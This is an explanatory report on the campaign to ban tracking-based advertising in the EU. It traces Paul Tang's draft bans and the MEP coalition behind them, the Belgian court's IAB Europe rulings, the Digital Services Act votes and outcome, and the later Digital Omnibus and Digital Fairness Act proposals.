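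Studies of AI-written messages have had mixed results on whether personalization makes them more persuasive. A survey of studies, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to up to nine personal attributes. On average, these messages were no more persuasive than a well-written general message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes mixed results, including a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent.

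Microtargeting can also do harm without changing many votes. If a party makes different promises to different groups, journalists and opponents may never see them all. Internal Meta documents cited by Allcott and colleagues list reduced accountability for politicians among the possible harms. Reduced accountability is a better argument against microtargeting than the claim that it controls voters, but a public archive of political advertisements would address part of the problem without a ban.

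### Whether consent is enough

Janssen also argued that companies can personalise advertisements in a privacy-friendly way under the GDPR, with customers in control of their data. If people can already refuse tracking, a ban mainly affects those who would have accepted it.

According to vzbv, people can't control something they have no way of understanding. Neither the user nor the website knows where the user's data will end up, and companies often use it for purposes the user never agreed to. Even a well-informed user cannot consent on other people's behalf to risks to an election or to national security.

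Many consent pop-ups steer people towards agreeing, and people see so many that they stop reading them. More and more websites offer a choice between paying and accepting tracking. One such subscription may be affordable, but few people can pay for dozens, so vzbv fears that privacy will become a privilege for the wealthy.

Das and colleagues found that some websites and apps track people before they have consented or after they have refused. Much of this is already illegal, so the finding could equally support better enforcement. Das and colleagues list stricter supervision as an option but doubt that it would be enough. They call for a serious debate about moving to contextual advertising or paid services, and suggest that the Netherlands could press for further European restrictions or a general ban in either case. Legal experts commissioned by vzbv were more hopeful about consent, arguing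 that it could work again once lawmakers had reduced the risks of the whole system.

A ban would make one part of enforcement easier, because regulators would no longer have to decide whether each user's consent was free and informed. They would still have to find out which data a company had used.

### What the Belgian court decided

The industry's main consent system is IAB Europe's Transparency and Consent Framework. When someone answers a consent pop-up, the framework records their choices in a string of characters and passes it to the companies in the advertising auction. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority found that the system broke the GDPR and fined IAB Europe €250,000. IAB Europe appealed, and the Market Court in Brussels ruled on 14 May 2025.

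Both sides welcomed the ruling. Amnesty International's *Brussels court ruling on tracking-based ads a major win* (2025) urged the industry to abandon surveillance-based advertising, and MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025) reported that the foundation of most online advertising was illegal. IAB Europe (2025) stressed that the court had annulled the regulator's decision and confirmed the association's limited role.

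The court annulled the decision, but only for procedural reasons. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the court then confirmed the infringements and the fine. It held that the string is personal data and that IAB Europe is a joint controller of it, sharing legal responsibility with the companies using the framework. According to DLA Piper's *Brussels Court of Appeal rules on IAB Europe and the TC String* (2025), the main breaches were that IAB Europe had no valid legal basis for processing the strings, did not inform users clearly and had not assessed the risks.

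The court rejected the regulator's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for what companies do with personal data during real-time bidding auctions. The regulator had not shown that IAB Europe influenced that stage, as the law firm Harbottle & Lewis explains in *Joint Controllers, TC Strings, and OpenRTB*. The court did not declare real-time bidding or tracking-based advertising illegal, and it did not examine version 2.2 of the framework, which was in use by then. Version 2.2 no longer lets companies rely on legitimate interest to personalise advertising, according to PPC Land's *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win*. DLA Piper adds that national regulators still have to judge each company's use of the framework separately.

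In January 2026 the same court annulled the regulator's approval of IAB Europe's plan to correct the framework. IAB Europe (2026) reported that the plan covered processing for which the association was not responsible, and that the regulator had not heard the association before deciding. The regulator had to decide again, almost four years after the original fine. The case shows how slow GDPR enforcement against a whole industry can be, but companies could also fight a ban in court for years.

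### The text of the ban

In 2021 Tang proposed versions of the ban in four of Parliament's committees, none with an exception for consent. The clearest version, a new Article 2a he proposed in the civil liberties committee, has three parts.

First, providers may not collect or process personal data "for the purpose of determining the recipients to whom advertisements are displayed". They may still choose an audience by context, such as keywords, the device's language setting or the geographical region, but only if this information cannot identify anyone, directly or in combination with other information. Without this condition, a company could call a phone's exact position "context" and use it to recognise the owner.

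The other versions differ in ways that matter:

| Committee and article | What providers may not do | Context they may use | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties, 2a | Collect or process personal data to determine who sees an advertisement | Keywords, device language, region | No identification of people |
| Economic affairs and civil liberties, 13a | Collect or process personal data to show digital advertising | Keywords, device language, "digital location" of the advertisement | No identification of a person or a clearly identifiable group |
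| Legal affairs, 13a | Collect or process personal data to show advertising to a specific person or group | Keywords, language, approximate location | Display in real time; no identification of a person or group |
| Internal market, 2a | Show advertising that does not rely on context | Keywords, language, approximate region | Delivery in real time; no storage of related data; no identification of a person or group |
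| Internal market, 13b | Use personal data, or traits inferred from it, to target or tailor advertising | No list | None |

The real-time requirement means that the advertisement has to depend on what the person is looking at now. Without it, a company might claim that the subjects of the pages someone read last week are "keywords". The ban on storage prevents the company from building up a history. But "related data" is vague and could include the records that advertisers need to count views and pay for them.

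The versions also cover different companies. Article 2a applies to "information society services", which include almost any commercial website. Article 13a applies to "intermediary services", such as social networks and marketplaces, which carry or store other people's content. A newspaper that publishes its own articles is not normally an intermediary, so Article 13a would clearly bind Facebook but might miss much of the open auction. The civil liberties version of Article 2a has a similar problem, because Tang's definition of "advertisement" in that committee covered only advertisements displayed by online platforms.

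One version of Article 13a forbids the use of personal data "for the purpose of showing digital advertising", which goes too far if read literally. A server needs an IP address to send any advertisement, and an IP address is often personal data. The phrase "determining the recipients" avoids this problem, but it may allow companies to keep tracking people to measure whether an advertisement worked.

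Tang's own amendments also left some doubt about consent. In two committees, his revision of an explanatory recital kept the Commission's reminder that companies need consent for targeted advertising. He also proposed that platforms explain their targeting to users, which a full ban would make largely unnecessary. These amendments were probably a fallback in case the ban failed. Amnesty International's *Tracking-based advertising* (2022), a briefing for MEPs, argued that the DSA could not change the GDPR's rules on consent and did not need to, because the harms of tracking go beyond data protection.

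### Four advertisements under the ban

Tang wrote in a recital that the ban should not hinder car advertisements on a motoring site, his example of contextual advertising. The only doubt comes from Article 13b, which forbids advertising based on assumptions about a user's economic or cultural identity, among other traits, because reading about sports cars invites such assumptions. The other versions would also leave room for harmful contextual advertising, such as vzbv's example of diet products advertised next to an article about eating disorders.

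**Retargeting after a shop visit.** Advertisers could no longer use the Utrecht woman's visit to a web shop to show her hiking boots beside the football report. They would need an identifier to find her again, and the ban forbids using one to choose her as a recipient. Under Article 13a, however, the shop and the newspaper might both fall outside the law, and it is unclear whether all the adtech companies between them would count as intermediaries. The shop could probably still recommend boots on its own website, since Tang's definition of an advertisement requires payment.

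A shop can give Facebook its customers' email addresses so that Facebook can find those customers among its users and show them an advertisement. Every version of the ban would forbid Facebook to do this, even if the customers had agreed. Facebook also couldn't use the list to leave existing customers out, because that too determines who sees the advertisement. The effect on political campaigns could be large, because 54 percent of the political advertisements that Facebook users saw in the study by Allcott and colleagues relied on such lists. It is less clear whether the shop could still email offers to its customers. An email is not an advertisement on a platform, but the internal market version also covers advertising that a provider "delivers".

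Three versions of the ban expressly allow a business such as a bakery to advertise by region or approximate location. The version of Article 13a for the economic affairs committee mentions only the "digital location" of the advertisement, which seems to mean the website or app. Because its list begins with "such as", a physical region might still be allowed. A website usually works out a visitor's region from the IP address, so it would have to process personal data briefly to show an advertisement that the law permits. None of the versions sets a minimum size for a region, and in a small village an approximate location may point to only a few households. The bakery could avoid most of these questions by advertising to every visitor on the local newspaper's website.

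## The coalition of MEPs, its allies and what became law

Tang's first proposals were milder than the ban he drafted in 2021. In June 2020, while Parliament was deciding what it wanted from the coming DSA, he asked the legal affairs committee to call for "a phase-out prohibition on personalised advertisements, starting with minors", according to Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/2019(INL)*. He was also responsible for the civil liberties committee's opinion on a related report. The draft asked only for limits on microtargeting, especially of vulnerable groups, and Tang proposed replacing this with the same phase-out, as Parltrack's *Activities of Paul TANG related to 2020/2018(INL)* shows.

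The legal affairs committee was considering a report by Tiemo Wölken, who deserves at least as much credit as Tang for what followed. Parliament adopted the resolution in October 2020 by 637 votes to 26, with 28 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act*, an official summary. MEPs asked the Commission to assess options for regulating targeted advertising, including a phase-out leading to a ban. They also wanted the rules to favour advertising that doesn't require "any tracking" of how people interact with content. Tang had proposed that wording to replace "extensive tracking" in the draft.

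The 637 MEPs who voted for the resolution asked for an assessment, not a ban, and accepted behavioural advertising for people who freely consent to it. They were also voting on content moderation, dispute settlement and smart contracts. The Commission was free to ignore the request, and its DSA proposal that December contained no ban.

### Thirteen founders or nineteen

The Tracking-free Ads Coalition launched on 28 January 2021, six weeks after the Commission had proposed the DSA. According to *ICCL’s Dr Johnny Ryan keynotes European Parliament launch of Tracking-free Ads Coalition* (Ryan, 2021), its aim at that point was to investigate whether Europe should prevent online surveillance. Ryan and Linda Worp of Ster gave talks. Tang then joined a discussion with Eliška Pírková of the digital rights group Access Now and Jens Redmer, who handled public policy on digital advertising for Google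 in Europe.

Ryan, writing five days later, named 13 founding MEPs. Paul Tang's *Broad support for strictly regulating tracking ads*, a statement from mid-2021, gives the number of founders as 19. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations that began supporting the coalition at about the same time, also counted 19 members. Most likely, 13 MEPs started the coalition, six more joined in the following months, and Tang counted them all as founders. By September the coalition had 20 members.

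Tang called himself a "co-initiator", which fits the evidence. He was one of the 13 and spoke for them at the launch, but others had prominent roles too. Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party, for example, became the civil liberties committee's rapporteur on the DSA.

Eight of the 13 belonged to Tang's group, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D). Three sat with the Greens/EFA, one with The Left and one, Karen Melchior, with the liberal group Renew Europe. None came from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, and that September the coalition still had members from only these four groups. The four groups together held barely more than half the seats, so the coalition needed support from nearly all the liberals or from some MEPs on the right to win a close vote.

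### What the allies contributed

EDRi helped to organise the launch and supplied research. It published two reports in 2021, one on how the advertising industry works and one on discrimination in online advertising. ICCL provided many of the figures Tang used. On the day the coalition announced its amendment to the DSA, ICCL announced a court case against IAB TechLab, the New York organisation that sets technical standards for online advertising. The case did not depend on the DSA, so it could continue even if the amendment failed. Tang said that all options were needed, including enforcement of existing law.

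The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) represents national consumer groups, and its support made the campaign look less like a specialist concern of privacy activists. When it joined in September, the coalition had 44 supporting organisations (BEUC, 2021). Pressure also came from outside the coalition. In June, consumer and civil rights organisations, NGOs and academics signed a letter urging the EU to consider a ban through the DSA and the United States to pass a privacy law (Consumer Federation of America, 2021).

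The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises the EU institutions on new laws, never joined the coalition but gave it official support. BEUC cited his view that surveillance-based advertising should be phased out and eventually banned. His advice was not binding, but it made it harder for opponents to dismiss the ban as an idea only activists took seriously.

Some companies had a commercial reason to want stricter rules. According to The Markup, the search engine DuckDuckGo, the publisher Axel Springer and the security company Avast hoped that such rules would favour contextual advertising and weaken Google and Meta. Avast was an awkward ally because it had sold its users' browsing data, which it collected through software that promised to protect them from tracking. It closed the subsidiary that sold the data in 2020, before the coalition existed, and in 2024 the US Federal Trade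 Commission made it pay $16.5 million for the sales. Avast's conduct has little bearing on the merits of a ban, but it shows that a company's support for privacy rules is weak evidence of how it treats its own users.

### A petition and a hundred letters

Tang also started AdsZuck, a campaign run by the S&D Group rather than by the coalition. It probably began in February or March 2021, because Tang referred to recent events in Australia, where Facebook had blocked news in a dispute over payments to publishers. The S&D Group's *AdsZucks* describes the aim as banning personalised advertisements "for once and for all". The group invited internet users to sign a petition.

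At the launch, Tang accused technology companies of "selling data on our private feelings to third parties". That description fits data brokers better than Facebook, which mostly does not share its data. The petition could not require the Commission or Parliament to act, so its main value was publicity.

In October 2021 Tang and 17 other MEPs wrote to the chief executives of Europe's 100 largest advertisers, asking why each company used tracking-based advertising and whether it was considering a change. Rasmus Andresen's *Brief an die CEO’s der 100 größten Werbeunternehmen wegen digitalem Marketing* (2021) contains the full letter. Tang's party, the PvdA, put the first question more bluntly in *Time for big companies to take responsibility*: "Why do you insist on using this system?" The signatories included Christel Schaldemose, the Danish Social Democrat who was leading Parliament's work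 on the DSA, but no members of the EPP.

The MEPs wrote that the *New York Times*, Ster and DuckDuckGo had alternatives to tracking that worked at least as well. All three sell advertising space, but the letter went to companies that buy it. A car maker would want to know whether contextual advertisements sell as many cars, which a publisher's higher revenue does not show. The MEPs wanted to collect the companies' answers and continue the discussion, but no reply seems to have become public.

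### The votes

Agence Europe reported that by the autumn of 2021 the EPP was "strongly against" a ban and a majority looked uncertain. The coalition's four groups held 23 of the 45 seats on the internal market committee, which led on the DSA. They could therefore lose a committee vote if a single member defected, unless someone on the right made up for it.

The committee's minutes (European Parliament, *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 13 december 2021*, 2021) identify amendments by number and not by subject, but they still show why the missing EPP votes mattered. On amendments 1464, 1806 and 1810, every member from S&D, the Greens and The Left voted in favour, as did two members from the far right. The whole EPP and six of the seven liberals voted against, and each amendment failed with 19 votes in favour.

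The committee approved its version of the DSA on 14 December by 36 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions. This version contained a ban on targeting minors but no general ban. IAB Europe, the industry's trade association, was relieved. In its *DSA IMCO vote* (2021), chief executive Townsend Feehan argued that a blanket ban would have done nothing for users' safety. Amnesty International thought the committee's text fell far short and urged MEPs to support stricter wording when the whole Parliament voted.

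In that vote, on 19 January 2022, MEPs rejected an outright ban, which Meyer (2022), in *European lawmakers vote to ban online advertising based on sensitive information*, describes as a far-left amendment. The coalition had also failed to win support for a total ban and tabled a compromise instead, according to a Euractiv article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *EU lawmakers reach agreement on Digital Services Act following last-minute legislative amendments*.

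MEPs then approved several narrower restrictions. A large majority supported a ban on using sensitive data, such as sexuality or political views, to target advertisements. A rule against tracking walls, which refuse access to people who don't accept tracking, passed by only 329 votes to 303, with 60 abstentions. MEPs also voted to forbid services from asking for consent once a user had refused through an automatic signal, such as one from a browser. IAB Europe (2022) objected that publishers could then never ask such a user for permission, even for a legitimate purpose.

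The next day Parliament adopted its full negotiating position by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Digital Services Act*. The Verge quoted Tang as calling it a "big win, with support from left to right". Breyer told The Markup that the rules were "a major achievement" and predicted that the vast majority of people would use the option to refuse tracking. People vs Big Tech, a network of campaign groups, welcomed the restrictions but regretted that Parliament had missed a historic chance to outlaw targeted advertising completely.

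The industry continued to oppose even the narrower rules. Greg Mroczkowski of IAB Europe warned that they could undermine existing law and "the entire ad-supported digital economy". Google was more careful in public, saying it supported the DSA and would study Parliament's text.

### What survived in the DSA

Tang's praise came three months before Parliament and the governments agreed on the final law. The table compares that law with Parliament's position, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022).

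| Issue | Parliament, January 2022 | Final DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data about adults | Platforms may use it for targeting with consent | Platforms may use it if the GDPR allows |
| Minors | No use of their personal data for targeted advertising | No advertising based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor |
| Special-category data | No targeting that uses it to reach vulnerable groups | No advertising based on profiling with such data |
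| Tracking walls | People who refuse must get fair access, for example with tracking-free advertising | No ban |
| Refusal through the browser | Services may not ask again | No such rule |
| Manipulative design | Ban, including in requests for consent | Ban, except for practices that the GDPR or consumer law covers |

Of the DSA's rules, those on minors and special-category data come closest to Tang's ban, because a platform cannot avoid them by obtaining consent. However, a platform that doesn't know a user is 15 may still show that user tracking-based advertisements. Both rules also cover only online platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and eBay, not news websites, according to Patrick Breyer's *EU Digital Services Act*.

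These rules would not stop the woman in Utrecht from seeing an ad for hiking boots beside the football report, because she is an adult, an interest in boots is not special-category data, and the newspaper is not an online platform.

Breyer, who had taken part in the negotiations, was much less happy than in January. He said the ban on using sensitive data had been "heavily watered down" and that industry and government interests had prevailed. His fellow Pirate Marcel Kolaja most regretted the loss of the browser signal, which could have ended many consent pop-ups, and accused the governments of favouring "digital giants". They may have done so, but their position was weaker than Parliament's from the start, so the outcome alone doesn't show that lobbying changed it during the talks.

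### Later attempts

Parliament recovered some of what it had lost, but only for political advertising. A regulation that MEPs adopted in 2024, most of which has applied since October 2025, requires a public archive of political advertisements. According to Patrick Breyer's *Political advertising*, it also bars websites from making access depend on consent to targeted political advertising and from showing consent requests to people whose browsers already signal a refusal. Breyer, who had again taken part, still complained that the law did not stop microtargeting. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU before the main rules took effect, which ended political microtargeting on their services without a legal ban.

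The next call for a general restriction came in July 2023, after the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against Facebook's legal basis for personalised advertising. Norway's data protection authority had also banned behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram for three months and threatened Meta with a fine of one million kroner a day, according to IAPP's *Group of MEPs want European Commission to ban online tracking* (2023). Two days after the Norwegian decision, ten MEPs asked the Commission for a moratorium on tracking people online throughout the EU. Agence Europe's *Ten MEPs call on European Commission to impose a moratorium* names Schaldemose among them and lists the same four groups that had formed the coalition, but it isn't clear whether Tang signed.

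Later that year Meta offered Europeans a choice between accepting tracking and paying for a subscription. Agence Europe reported that 36 MEPs objected to the price, which could reach €300 a year. Tang's involvement is again unclear. The rule against tracking walls that Parliament had narrowly approved in 2022 might have prevented Meta's offer. That would have depended largely on whether regulators considered a subscription a "fair and reasonable" alternative, but the example Parliament had given was tracking-free advertising, not payment.

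### The Digital Omnibus

Tang left Parliament in 2024, before the two most recent disputes began. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules on data and privacy. Its Article 88b would have required websites to respect a choice users make once in their browsers, much as Parliament had wanted in the DSA. Germany and Google opposed the article, and by June 2026 EU governments planned to delete it after intensive lobbying, according to Dachwitz (2026) in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*.

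They did so in the negotiating position that their ambassadors agreed on 21 October. Under that position, a website would have to wait four months before asking again for consent that a user had refused (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). It would not need consent for cookies that serve one of six purposes, including measuring contextual advertisements and limiting how often someone sees the same one.

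This would make contextual advertising easier to sell, because publishers could prove to advertisers that even people who had refused tracking had seen an advertisement. Tracking-based advertising would remain legal with consent.

The governments also want to change how the law treats data that a company has stripped of direct identifiers. The GDPR would keep its current definition of personal data but add wording on this stripped data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Rijo calls the result a "relative" definition, under which the same data may be personal for a company that can link it to someone but not for one that can't. This could matter a great deal for advertising, where many companies know a person only by a cookie number. It would also matter for any future ban in the form Tang proposed, since most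 of his versions forbade the use of "personal data".

Talks between the two institutions can't begin until Parliament has a position. MEPs have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, judged that 248 of the EPP's amendments would weaken privacy. The camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026).

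### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that covers manipulative design, influencers, subscriptions and computer games as well as advertising. Its Article 12 would extend the DSA's two advertising bans to businesses that are not online platforms, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). This would largely close the gap Breyer pointed out in 2022. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases, a power it lacks under current consumer law, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

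The new ban would still apply only if a business used special-category data or was reasonably certain that it was dealing with a minor. Businesses would not have to collect extra data to check ages. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader rule against personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but it left this rule out of Article 12. The broader rule might have covered advertisers who targeted people in financial trouble, even though debt is not special-category data.

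In *Eine verpasste Chance*, Dachwitz (2026) calls the proposal a missed opportunity because it leaves tracking and the trade in personal data largely untouched. He finds this especially disappointing because the Commission's own study had recently documented the advertising market's failures, and he blames a political climate in Brussels that favours deregulation. He hopes for a separate "Digital Advertising Act", which the Commission has not proposed. Parliament and the governments have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act. Its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force.
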